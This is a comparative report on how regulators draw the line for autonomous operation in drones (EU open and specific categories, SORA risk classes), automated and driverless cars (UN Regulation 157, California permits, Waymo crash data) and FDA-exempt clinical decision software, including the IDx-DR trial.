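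The pilot's duty has an exception for a lost radio link. Many drones fly home by themselves when they lose the signal, and nobody can intervene during the return. *GM1 Article 2(17) Definitions*, the UK Civil Aviation Authority's guidance on the same definition, confirms that a pre-programmed return of this kind does not count as autonomous operation.

EASA attributes the ban to the level of verification that autonomous drones need, and nobody carries out such checks before an open-category flight. But the ban applies however little harm the drone could do, so the EU treats autonomy as a reason for prior approval separate from risk. A 200-gram drone that nobody can stop needs an authorisation to fly over an empty field, even though a 20 kg drone can fly there without one if a pilot is watching.

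### How the risk assessment works

Approval is simpler for some operators in the specific category. If a flight fits one of the standard scenarios in the regulation, the operator submits a declaration and may start the flight once the authority has checked only that the declaration is complete. EASA also publishes ready-made risk assessments for common types of flight. An experienced company can obtain a light unmanned aircraft system (UAS) operator certificate, which may allow it to start operations without an authorisation or a declaration.

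Other operators use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment, or SORA, a ten-step method developed by an international group of aviation authorities. The current version, SORA 2.5, sets a target of fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours. For collisions with crewed aircraft, the target is fewer than one per 10 million flight hours in mostly uncontrolled airspace, and one per billion where air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart. EASA considers these targets equivalent to those of the open and certified categories, although each higher category requires more proof of safety.

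The operator first looks up the ground risk class, a number from 1 to 10, in a published table. The class depends on the drone's size and top speed and on the highest population density in the area it flies over. Each higher density band usually adds one class, which means roughly ten times the risk. Mitigations such as a parachute then lower the class. The air risk class, from a to d, describes how often the drone is likely to meet crewed aircraft.

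A second table combines the two classes into a specific assurance and integrity level (SAIL) from I to VI. In airspace of class a or b, the ground risk mostly determines the level. In class c the level is at least IV, and in class d it is always VI. The level determines how strictly the operator must meet 17 safety objectives, which cover areas such as maintenance, crew training, the radio link and bad weather.

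### A delivery drone over scattered houses

Suppose a company wants to deliver parcels beyond the pilot's sight. Its drone is 2 metres across, weighs 15 kg and has a top speed of 30 metres per second. At most 200 people per square kilometre live below the route, which counts as sparsely populated under SORA. Suppose also that the air risk class is b, meaning that the chance of meeting a crewed aircraft is low but not negligible.

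The drone falls in the column for sizes up to 3 metres and speeds up to 35 metres per second. The row for fewer than 500 people per square kilometre gives ground risk class 5. The company can subtract one class for sheltering, because most people below are indoors and a drone under 25 kg is unlikely to break through a roof. It can subtract another for a parachute if the designer has evidence that the parachute reduces the danger by about 90 per cent. With both reductions, the final ground risk class is 3, which combined with air risk class b gives SAIL II.

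A rough calculation shows where these classes come from. SORA assumes that a crash of a drone this size endangers 65 square metres of ground and kills most people in it. With 200 people per square kilometre, that makes 0.013 expected deaths per crash. To stay below one death per million hours, the drone could crash at most once in 13,000 hours. If nine out of ten people are indoors, the limit becomes one crash in 1,300 hours, and adding the parachute makes it one in 130. The limit without the parachute is close to the one crash per 1,000 hours that EASA's guidance implies for SAIL III, the level the company would have with sheltering alone.

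Now the company wants to serve a suburb with 3,000 people per square kilometre. Nothing about the drone has changed, but the ground risk class starts at 6 instead of 5. With both mitigations it falls to 4, and the level rises from II to III. The table shows the result for other combinations, with the air risk class still at b:

| Highest population density per km² | Initial ground risk class | SAIL without mitigations | SAIL with sheltering | SAIL with sheltering and parachute |
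|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 500 (scattered houses) | 5 | IV | III | II |
| Under 5,000 (suburb) | 6 | V | IV | III |
| Under 50,000 (city centre) | 7 | VI | V | IV |

Over a dense crowd, the initial ground risk class is 8, and the company cannot reduce it for sheltering. SORA covers operations only up to a final class of 7, so without a parachute this flight would fall into the certified category. A change in the airspace can matter more than a change on the ground. If the air risk class rose from b to c, the flight over scattered houses would be at level IV even with the parachute.

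The population count includes a buffer around the flight area, where the drone might come down after a failure. In EASA's example of a multirotor drone flying at a height of 100 metres and a speed of 10 metres per second, a simple rule gives a buffer 114 metres wide, and a more exact calculation reduces it to 49 metres. A winged drone is harder to contain because it can glide. In another example, the buffer is almost 3 kilometres wide if only the motor stops. Designing the drone so that its control surfaces also lock, which prevents it from gliding, reduces the buffer to 151 metres and can keep a whole town out of the count.

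The company must also consider where the drone might go if it flew out of control. It checks the average population density within three minutes' flight at top speed, here 5.4 kilometres. If that average is below 5,000 people per square kilometre and no gathering of 40,000 or more is taking place within a kilometre, the drone need only meet the lowest of three containment standards.

### What each level demands

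SORA grades the safety objectives as low, medium or high in robustness. The grade is the lower of two ratings, one for how much a measure reduces the risk and one for how certain that reduction is. An excellent parachute with no test results is therefore graded low. For low assurance, the operator generally declares that it meets the objective. For medium assurance it also supplies evidence, and for high assurance the authority or a body it designates checks the claim.

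| SAIL | Objectives with no proof required | Low | Medium | High | Usual check of the drone's design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 9 | 8 | 0 | 0 | Designer's statement |
| II | 6 | 10 | 1 | 0 | Designer's statement |
| III | 1 | 6 | 9 | 1 | Designer's statement |
| IV | 0 | 0 | 13 | 4 | EASA design verification report |
| V | 0 | 0 | 2 | 15 | EASA type certificate |
| VI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17 | EASA type certificate |

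When the delivery company moves from scattered houses to the suburb, it has to prove that it meets 16 objectives instead of 11. At level II, it can show its competence by describing its checklists, training and responsibilities in its operations manual. At level III, the authority or a designated body audits the company before the first flight. The company must also prove that the drone can cope with bad weather, which it did not have to do before.

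If the company flew over the suburb without a parachute, it would be at level IV, and EASA would have to verify the design. The specific category therefore has a second certification boundary, between levels III and IV. Every SORA applicant needs an authorisation for the operation, but up to level III the national authority may accept the designer's own declaration about the drone. However, applicants who claim the highest grade for a parachute or for containment need a report from EASA at any level.

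### Easy to check, except for the software

Some of the open-category limits can be checked without knowing how a drone works. A police officer can use a kitchen scale to check whether it weighs less than 250 grams. The class mark is on the drone, and anyone nearby can see whether it is over a crowd. A software update does not change the drone's weight. Other open-category conditions are vaguer. For instance, a pilot must "reasonably" expect to endanger nobody, and two pilots may disagree about whether a flight meets that condition.

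The rule on autonomy is much harder to check, because someone watching a drone from the ground can't tell whether a pilot could intervene. An inspector would have to test the controls or examine the software.

The specific category also depends on less certain facts. Some population maps use census data, which record where people live, so an industrial estate may appear empty while thousands of people work there. EASA expects authorities to designate suitable maps and lets operators propose corrections. An operator who picks a map that shows fewer people could lower the ground risk class without making anyone safer, so the authority's choice of map is part of the boundary.

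SORA covers only fatal accidents to people outside the operation. It has no scale for injuries, and it excludes damage to critical infrastructure and harm to privacy, security and the environment. Elsewhere, the regulation requires applicants to confirm that they comply with privacy law, and it lets countries close areas to drones for reasons of privacy or security. But in the open category, somebody can fly a 240-gram camera drone over a neighbour's garden without taking an exam. Ordinary privacy law still applies, though the weight limit does not prevent the filming. Requiring authorisation does not stop deliberate misuse either, because somebody planning an attack will not apply for it.

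The target is a rate of deaths per flight hour, so it does not limit total deaths as drones fly more hours. If drones flew 10 million hours a year at exactly the target rate, they would kill ten people a year on the ground. SORA also leaves collisions between drones to a future version. For now, EASA expects companies with many drones to keep their own aircraft apart, but this does not address collisions between drones from different companies on the same route.

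### Recent revisions and the American approach

EASA adopted SORA 2.5 in September 2025. EASA's *ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025) states that the aim was to simplify the process while keeping safety high. Under SORA 2.5, emergency response plans no longer count as a mitigation for ground risk and are instead part of the safety objective on operating procedures. Operators at every level must still plan for the aftermath of a crash, but doing so no longer helps them reach a lower level.

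EASA left the older SORA 2.0 guidance in force, and national authorities managed the changeover to SORA 2.5. Norway, which applies the EU rules, accepted new applications under SORA 2.0 until 31 March 2026 (Civil Aviation Authority Norway, *Overgang til SORA 2.5*, 2025). Norwegian authorisations last two years, so some companies may fly under the old assessment into 2028. Declarations based on countries' own standard scenarios lost their validity on 1 January 2026, and operators who had relied on them now need to fit an EU scenario or obtain an authorisation.

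In the United States, the ordinary limits for small drones are almost the same: 55 pounds (25 kg), 400 feet (122 metres) and flight within the pilot's sight. Companies have usually needed a waiver to fly beyond the pilot's sight, as Drone Express did. A European applicant, by contrast, can look up the likely level and the evidence it requires before buying a drone. In August 2025, the FAA proposed general rules to replace most of these waivers. Operators would need a permit or, for larger operations, a certificate, with stricter conditions over more densely populated areas. Manufacturers would declare that their drones meet accepted standards, much as designers do in Europe up to level III.

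## Automated driving, from slow motorway traffic to driverless taxis

Cars have no equivalent of the open category for drones. Under UN vehicle regulations and in California, every system that takes over the driving needs an approval or a permit first, even at low speed. The boundary is between driving that an authority may approve without a human in charge and driving that a person must still supervise. Since 2020, regulators have extended approval for driving without a human in charge from motorway traffic jams to city taxis, though in one well-known case a regulator narrowed it again.

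Engineers describe the steps with a scale from SAE International, an engineering association. At Level 2, the system steers and brakes, but the driver must watch the road the whole time. At Level 3, the driver may look away under stated conditions but must take over on request. At Level 4, the car needs no driver within its operating domain. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation, notes in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that Level 3 cars are very rare.

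### From 60 to 130 km/h

The first binding international rule for Level 3 cars was UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping. The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body in which countries agree on common vehicle standards, adopted it in June 2020. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that follows vehicle regulation, reports that 42 parties voted in favour and one abstained. The regulation came into force on 22 January 2021, according to the UN treaty record.

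Under the original rule, a car could drive itself only at speeds up to 60 km/h on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. According to the legal news service Mondaq, the driver also had to be belted in the driver's seat and available to take over, the system had to be free of detected faults, and a data recorder had to be working.

These conditions remove most of the difficult decisions. *Automated Lane Keeping Systems*, from Germany's federal road research institute (BASt), gives a motorway traffic jam as the typical use. In a jam, nobody crosses the road, nothing comes the other way and collisions are usually slow. BASt ran driving tests and developed test scenarios for the draft. It explains that the system must recognise its own limits in time to hand over, and must keep driving for at least 10 seconds after it calls the driver. If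 the driver does not respond, the system starts a manoeuvre to minimise the risk. If something happens too suddenly for a handover, the system must brake or swerve by itself. The driver is therefore a backup for foreseeable problems, such as the end of a suitable stretch of road, but not for sudden emergencies.

In September 2020, four months before the regulation came into force, Germany proposed raising the speed limit to 130 km/h and allowing lane changes. Most delegations named in the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* supported the proposal, including China, France and the United Kingdom. The World Forum extended the regulation to lorries and buses in November 2021, then adopted the higher limit and lane changes in June 2022. The higher limit took effect in January 2023 in countries that chose to apply it.

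Raising the limit from 60 to 130 km/h gives a car 4.7 times as much kinetic energy at top speed and increases the distance it covers during a 10-second handover from 167 to 361 metres. According to Driving Vision News, the stated reason for the amendment was the experience of various countries since June 2020, but the regulation had been in force for only 17 months. That experience could show whether handovers worked in practice, but hardly how often serious crashes would happen at more than twice the speed. Germany's early proposal also suggests that 130 km/h was the goal from the start and that the record at 60 km/h had little influence on the new limit.

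The World Forum added safeguards along with the higher speed. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the amendment covers emergency vehicles, the manoeuvre that follows a failed handover, and data collection. Future Transport-News reports that the recorder must also log each lane change the system starts. FEMA, the European motorcyclists' federation, was still worried and insisted in *United Nations will allow automated cars to manoeuvre at higher speeds* (2022) that motorcyclists' safety must come first when automated cars change lanes at high speed.

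On a motorway without a speed limit, a motorcycle travelling at 200 km/h gains 28 metres a second on a car travelling at 100 km/h, so a rider 140 metres behind reaches the car in five seconds. A 2025 proposal, also recorded by GlobalAutoRegs, would restrict ordinary automated lane changes to roads where the system can "assess and handle the speed of an approaching vehicle". This would narrow part of the boundary that the 2022 amendment widened.

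### What became of the approved cars

The best-known Level 3 system was Drive Pilot, which Mercedes-Benz introduced in 2021. Mercedes offered it on two expensive models, the S-Class and the electric EQS, and brought it to the United States in late 2023. The system's top speed was eventually raised to 95 km/h in Germany but stayed at 60 km/h in the United States pending further approval, according to Carscoops.

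In January 2026, Mercedes dropped Drive Pilot from the revised S-Class, and EVMagz expected the EQS to follow later in the year. TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* attributes the decision to rising costs, limited usefulness and changes among suppliers. None of these reasons concerns crashes. Mercedes told WardsAuto that it would instead offer an advanced Level 2 system in the United States and work on a Level 3 system for speeds of up to 81 mph (130 km/h).

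So for three years the UN limit was higher than the speed the product could reach, and the system still did not cover its costs. The replacement also makes the driver responsible again, which isn't obviously safer, because supervising a machine is monotonous and, as IIHS points out, many drivers trust Level 2 systems too much.

### A safety case instead of a list of conditions

On 24 June 2026, the World Forum adopted the first global rules for cars that need no driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules consist of a UN regulation for approving vehicles, numbered 185 in the final draft according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), and a global technical regulation with similar content, which countries can use as the basis for national rules. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*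 (2026) reported that the European Union, China, Japan and the United States, among others, supported the rules, which were expected to come into force about a month later.

Regulation No. 157 specifies the roads an automated system may use and its top speed. The new UN rules are not tied to any one use, as Siddartha Khastgir, a specialist in safe autonomy, notes in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026). They require the manufacturer to present a safety case, which the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. The system must drive at least as well as a competent human and pose no unreasonable risk.

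Suppose a company wants to run a driverless night bus through a city centre. Under Regulation No. 157 it could not apply for approval, because people walk across the route. Under the new rules, the company first needs an audited safety management system, which is a set of procedures for finding and dealing with hazards throughout the life of the bus. The company then tests the bus in simulation, on a track and on real roads. It might simulate 10,000 versions of a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van and stage 50 of them on the track with a dummy. The rules also set credibility criteria for the simulator, because the 10,000 results are of little use if the real bus needs two metres more to stop than the simulated one. Once the bus is in service, the company must monitor and report how it performs, and an onboard recorder must store the safety data.

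This approach combines several kinds of evidence, which makes sense because proving a car safe through test driving alone would take some 275 million miles. It also lets the authority approve a bus route that the drafters of the rules did not foresee. But nobody at the roadside can check a safety case, whereas outsiders could check the old list, as they can the weight limits for drones. The words "competent" and "unreasonable" also leave the authority to judge how much risk is acceptable, with no single number to hold it to.

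Much then depends on the quality of the audit. GlobalAutoRegs reports that Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the World Forum in March 2026 that the drafts rely more on safety management. An auditor who mostly sees procedures may miss a fault in the resulting software. FIA, the international motoring federation, sensibly called the rules the start of an evolving framework in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), and warned against treating them as the final validation of the technology.

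### California's permits and the Cruise suspension

California approves automated driving company by company. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, for testing without one and for deployment, in which the public uses the cars. The DMV can suspend any permit immediately if it finds an unreasonable risk. Because the permits are separate, it can also move a company back to an earlier stage without taking its cars off the road entirely.

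It did this to Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. Cruise had won approval for driverless taxis in San Francisco in June 2022, and its cars had since been involved in a series of blockages and collisions, as The Drive reports. On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in the city and fled. The impact threw the pedestrian in front of a Cruise car, which struck them too. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, add that the car then dragged the pedestrian, probably causing further injury.

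Cruise did not cause the first impact, and a human driver might also have failed to avoid the second. Cruise's software decided what the car did next, so the regulator needed a full account of it. According to the DMV, Cruise did not at first provide the complete video. Cruise disputed this and said it had shared the material promptly.

On 24 October, the California DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gives the legal grounds. The department found that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise's conduct made testing an unreasonable risk. It also cited the company's misrepresentation of safety information. The suspension had no end date, and Cruise had to satisfy the department before it would reinstate the permits. Cruise kept its permit to test with a safety driver.

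Cruise soon stopped its driverless service across the United States, including in states where California's decision had no force. Teoh and colleagues say that the crash and one in 2018, when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, were each enough to damage public confidence and shut down a programme. Waymo, Cruise's main competitor, kept expanding, so RAND's fear that one bad crash could stop the whole industry did not come true.

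Crash statistics could not have shown whether Cruise was unusually dangerous, because Cruise did not publish the mileage needed to calculate a comparable crash rate. Teoh and colleagues found 41 driverless Cruise crashes between 2021 and 2024 that a reasonable person might have reported to the police. Of these, 38 happened in 2023, when Waymo had 16 such crashes. When a regulator relies on a company's reports, one misleading report weakens all of the company's other evidence, which is a good reason to treat misrepresentation as grounds for suspension in its own right.

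### How often driverless taxis crash

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, publishes its crashes and mileage. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crash rates with those of human drivers of passenger vehicles in the same areas, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the districts where its cars drive most.

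| Outcome of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |

Waymo shows its confidence intervals only in graphs, so the last column is a rough calculation from its rounded figures. Those figures imply about 3 crashes with serious injuries, 183 with any injury and 80 with an airbag. The calculation treats the human rates as exact, so the true uncertainty is greater.

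That uncertainty comes partly from unreported crashes. Waymo assumes that the police never hear of 32 per cent of injury crashes and raises its estimate of the human crash rate accordingly. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent instead of 82.

The independent study by Teoh and colleagues avoids the correction by counting only crashes that a person might have reported to the police. The researchers started with 977 incidents that companies had reported to the federal government and removed those that were not true crashes, were not on public roads or did not involve the automation. They then read the descriptions of the remaining 736 and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each one, ignoring the cost of damaged sensors. The answer was yes or maybe for 159, of which 64 involved a Waymo car without a driver.

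Over about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas, again without freeways. Waymo therefore crashed about a third as often (ratio 0.32, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.25 to 0.40). For crashes with non-fatal injuries, the ratio was 0.19 (0.11 to 0.32). Waymo's overall crash rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, and about the same in Austin, where it had driven little. For cyclists the ratio was 1.19, but this rests on three crashes and the interval runs from 0.38 to 3.69, so Waymo's true rate could be much lower or much higher than the human rate.

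Waymo's measured safety advantage depends heavily on which human drivers it is compared with. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human benchmark of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Waymo's benchmark focuses on the busy districts where its taxis work and adds unreported crashes, whereas the independent study uses police reports from the whole urban area. Waymo's injury crash rate is well below both benchmarks, so the existence of an advantage is much more certain than its size.

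Another difficulty is that driverless taxis are often empty, so fewer people can get hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, measured this for all operators, not only Waymo. Among crashes above the same severity threshold, 28 per cent of those involving driverless cars injured somebody, compared with 66 per cent of those involving human drivers. When Jang counted only driverless cars with passengers, the share rose to 44 per cent, so empty cars explain about 42 per cent of the gap. They don't account for the lower crash rates, however. Waymo's airbags fire whether or not anyone is on board, and crashes that set off airbags fell by as much as injuries did.

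In the more serious rear-end crashes in Jang's study, driverless cars ran into another vehicle about once for every eight times that another vehicle ran into them. Human drivers hit and are hit equally often. The pattern is similar when Waymo's cars are excluded, but the numbers are so small that the uncertainty interval is very wide.

Waymo says it has not yet driven far enough for a meaningful comparison of deaths. Its total is close to the 275 million miles in the earlier calculation, but it drove those miles with several generations of hardware and software rather than one unchanged system.

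All of these comparisons are with actual human drivers, including drunk, tired and distracted ones. The new UN rules set a higher standard because their benchmark is a competent driver, who is better than the average one. A car could beat every human rate in the table and still fall short of that standard in a particular situation.

Thousands of driverless cars can share one fault in a way that human drivers do not, and a low average crash rate may hide it. In the United States, for example, drivers must stop when a school bus is letting children on or off. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* reports that Austin's school district documented 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses in the first months of the 2025–26 school year. Waymo decided to recall its software, according to WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after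 its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. The federal road safety regulator NHTSA opened an investigation covering about 3,067 vehicles.

Crash rates also don't count other kinds of harm, such as a stopped car holding up a fire engine. During a power cut in December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped and blocked streets in San Francisco.

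### Safer, easier to test or easier to sell

UN Regulation No. 157 first allowed automated driving on motorways, away from pedestrians, whereas Waymo started its public service on city streets, among pedestrians and cyclists, and left freeways until later. When Waymo opened its Dallas service to everyone in August 2026, it was about to begin driverless tests on the city's freeways, which it called the last step before taking passengers there.

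Both starting points involved low speeds. Nearly half of the Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues analysed were on roads with a limit of 25 mph (40 km/h) or less, compared with 8 per cent of the human crashes. Mistakes at low speed do less harm, and a slow car can often deal with trouble by stopping, whereas stopping in a lane on a fast motorway creates a new danger. Safety is therefore a good explanation for why automated driving began at low speeds, but it doesn't explain the choice of road.

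Motorway jams and city streets are each easier to test in one respect. Few kinds of event happen in a motorway jam, so a regulator can write a fairly complete list of tests for it. Far more kinds happen in a city, but they happen often, so a fleet of taxis soon collects evidence about them. Freeways are harder to assess. Waymo still leaves them out of its safety comparison because it has driven too few miles there, and 271 million miles in other conditions can't make up for the shortage.

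Sales best explain why the companies chose different roads. A taxi company earns its fares in cities, where people make many short trips. A private buyer is more likely to want relief from motorway driving, but Drive Pilot offered it only in narrow conditions and on expensive cars. Waymo could also expand in steps, without customers paying in advance. In a new city, it tests with a specialist in the car, then lets employees ride without one, and later opens the service to the public. Mercedes had to sell the whole car first, with a system that most buyers could use only occasionally. This puts a practical limit on a regulator's ability to start with the easiest cases. If a system is permitted in too few conditions to be worth paying for, few cars will use it, and the regulator will learn little.

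## Medical software that decides without a doctor

In the United States, some medical software needs no approval if a health professional can check its advice. Software that decides alone is a regulated medical device. Similarly, under European rules, a drone flight can stay in the open category only if a pilot can intervene.

Software meant to diagnose or treat disease is ordinarily a medical device under US law, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates it. The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk, and companies can sell most devices in the lowest class without prior review. The exemption for decision support goes further, because the law does not count exempt software as a device. The FDA dates this exemption to the 21st Century Cures Act, a federal law enacted on 13 December 2016.

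### The four conditions

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's current guidance, explains when software is exempt. It must meet all four of these conditions:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from a system such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's diagnosis, a test result or a clinical guideline.
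3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It lets that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

The first two conditions concern the data. One blood glucose result from a laboratory counts as medical information, but a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern, so software that analyses the stream is a device. The FDA accepts a continuum between the two. The third condition excludes from the exemption any software that advises patients or their carers, such as a program that calculates a diabetic's insulin dose. However, the FDA chooses not to enforce the device rules for some low-risk products.

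The fourth condition matters most for autonomy. The FDA recommends that the developer describe in plain language what data the software uses, how the algorithm works, how it was validated and on which patients. The software should also point out missing or unusual data about the patient. The FDA gives the example of two programs that search a database of clinical studies, one to rank chemotherapy drugs and the other to rank depression treatments. The cancer program is exempt because it gives the doctor the full study reports and identifies the studies that best match the patient. The depression program does neither, so it is a device. Its developer could make it exempt by supplying the missing information, without changing the ranking method.

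None of the four conditions concerns how much harm a wrong recommendation could do. Software that ranks cancer drugs can be exempt, while a program that diagnoses bronchitis from the sound of a cough is regulated. Congress relied on somebody being able to catch mistakes, even serious ones. However, the exemption does not apply to software that meets the criteria for the highest-risk class of device, and the health secretary can remove it from software that is reasonably likely to have serious consequences for health.

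### What the FDA changed in January 2026

The FDA's 2022 guidance drew complaints that it added conditions Congress had never written, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The FDA replaced it on 6 January 2026. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, report that the FDA commissioner wanted to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". They also say it was unusual for the agency to make such large changes without asking for public comment. The statute did not change and the guidance is not binding, so a later commissioner could reverse it just as quickly.

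The main relaxation concerns software that recommends a single option. Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*, a consultancy's comparison of the two versions, describes this as a looser reading of the third condition. The FDA still holds that a specific output or directive fails that condition because it goes beyond a recommendation. But the agency will not enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other requirements. Unlike the kind of waiver described earlier, this policy has no end date and applies to any company whose software fits the description.

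The FDA illustrates the new policy with pairs of programs that differ in one detail:

| Software the FDA leaves alone | Change that brings it under regulation |
|---|---|
| Predicts the risk of future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts a heart problem in the next 24 hours |
| Recommends one antibiotic on the basis of symptoms and medical history | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |
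| Summarises a radiologist's findings and suggests a diagnosis | Analyses the image itself |
| Suggests a course of care for chronic back pain | Does so for acute back pain after an injury |

In 2022 the FDA treated time-critical software as failing the third condition. It now considers urgency under the fourth, reasoning that a professional in a hurry is unlikely to have time to review the advice. It also considers how automated the software is. The National Law Review noticed that the 6 January text still mentioned urgency once under the third condition and suspected an oversight. The FDA corrected the passage on 29 January. An alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is regulated under either version.

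A system that decides alone fails the third and fourth conditions, because it replaces the professional's judgement and nobody reviews its reasons. The 2026 changes relax the rules for software that gives a doctor one answer, but only if the doctor still makes the decision, so they do not help the developer of a system that decides alone.

### Whether clinicians really check

The exemption depends on clinicians reviewing the advice, not just accepting it. The FDA warns of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion, and says it grows under time pressure. There is good experimental evidence that it also affects professionals who are not in a hurry.

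In an experiment published in *Radiology* in 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to sort mammograms into the standard categories of suspicion for breast cancer. The radiologists saw suggested categories that they believed came from an AI system, but the researchers had deliberately made some of them wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct category 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent of the time when it was wrong. Even among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82 to 46 per cent.

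Jabbour and colleagues tested something closer to the fourth condition, whether an explanation helps clinicians notice bad advice. In their 2023 *JAMA* study, 457 hospital clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. Without AI, they were right 73 per cent of the time. A reasonably good model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 if it also highlighted the parts of the X-ray behind its prediction. The researchers also used deliberately biased models, one of which gave a high probability of pneumonia to every patient aged 80 or over. These lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 with the highlighted explanation, a difference too small to rule out chance.

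Both experiments involved images, which exempt software may not analyse, and neither put patients at risk. A highlighted patch on an X-ray is also a poorer explanation than those the FDA asks for. A doctor can look up a guideline and see whether the patient meets its criteria, but a highlighted patch is hard to check. So the results do not refute the exemption for software that matches patients to published guidelines. They are a serious problem for software that relies on a statistical model, even a well-documented one, because a description of the training data won't necessarily help a doctor spot a patient for whom the model is wrong.

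Clinicians can also err by ignoring warnings that matter. Van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed research on drug safety alerts in 2006 and found that doctors overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of them. Many of those alerts were trivial, so ignoring them was often reasonable, but a doctor used to dismissing useless alerts may also dismiss an important one. The FDA's examples of exempt software include alerts about drug interactions.

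ai@cam's *Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), a comment from the University of Cambridge's AI programme, warns that a person may remain nominally responsible for a decision that the system has already settled. If that happens with exempt software, the software is in effect deciding alone, but without the trial that an openly autonomous system would have had to pass. A high agreement rate doesn't settle the question, because clinicians who accept 99 per cent of the advice may be checking excellent software or may not be checking at all.

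### IDx-DR and its narrow purpose

The first system to pass such a trial was IDx-DR, which the FDA authorised in April 2018. It looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the blood vessels of the retina that can cause blindness. A member of staff at an ordinary doctor's surgery photographs both eyes, and the software returns a result without a clinician having to interpret the photographs. If it finds more than mild retinopathy, the patient should see an eye specialist; otherwise, the patient should repeat the test in 12 months.

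IDx-DR analyses images and gives a specific diagnostic output without a clinician reviewing it, so it could not have qualified for the exemption. The FDA reviewed it through the De Novo route, which is for new types of device with low to moderate risk.

The FDA authorised the software only for adults aged 22 or over with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and only with photographs from one camera model, the Topcon NW400. It excluded patients with persistent vision loss, blurred vision or floaters, and those who had had laser treatment, surgery or injections in the eye. It also excluded pregnant patients, because retinopathy can advance quickly during pregnancy and the software was not meant to assess fast-moving disease. The FDA told patients not to substitute the test for a full eye examination, since the software did not look for other conditions.

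### How the trial worked

Abràmoff and colleagues described the trial in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2018. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites in the United States, where staff operated the system after standard training. Certified photographers then took a more thorough set of images of each patient's eyes, and an independent centre in Wisconsin graded these without using the software. The centre's grades served as the correct answers.

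The researchers had set two pass marks in advance. The software had to achieve a sensitivity above 85 per cent, meaning that it found more than 85 per cent of the patients with the disease. It also had to achieve a specificity above 82.5 per cent, meaning that it correctly cleared more than 82.5 per cent of the others. For the 819 patients with complete results, the counts were:

| | Software detected disease | Software did not | Total |
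|---|---|---|---|
| More than mild retinopathy | 173 | 25 | 198 |
| Mild or none | 65 | 556 | 621 |

Raw sensitivity was therefore 87.4 per cent and raw specificity 89.5 per cent. Because the trial had deliberately recruited extra high-risk patients, Abràmoff and colleagues also calculated adjusted figures of 87.2 and 90.7 per cent. The software produced a result for 96 per cent of the patients whom the reading centre could grade.

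Both estimates passed, but the evidence was stronger for specificity. Its 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 88.3 to 92.7 per cent, well above the required minimum. The interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8 to 91.2 per cent, so the true figure could be below the required 85. Only 198 patients had the disease, and narrowing the interval would have taken many more. The trial was still large enough to test limits this modest. A limit of one missed case in a thousand would have required thousands of patients with the disease, as the sample-size formula implies.

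Suppose a clinic tests 1,000 people with diabetes, of whom 100 have more than mild retinopathy. At the adjusted rates, the software would refer 87 of the 100 and miss 13. It would also refer 84 people who did not need it, so about half the referrals would be unnecessary. An unnecessary referral takes a specialist's time and causes some worry. The 13 missed patients are the greater concern, but the disease usually progresses slowly and the next test is due in a year.

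### Why this disease and this setting came first

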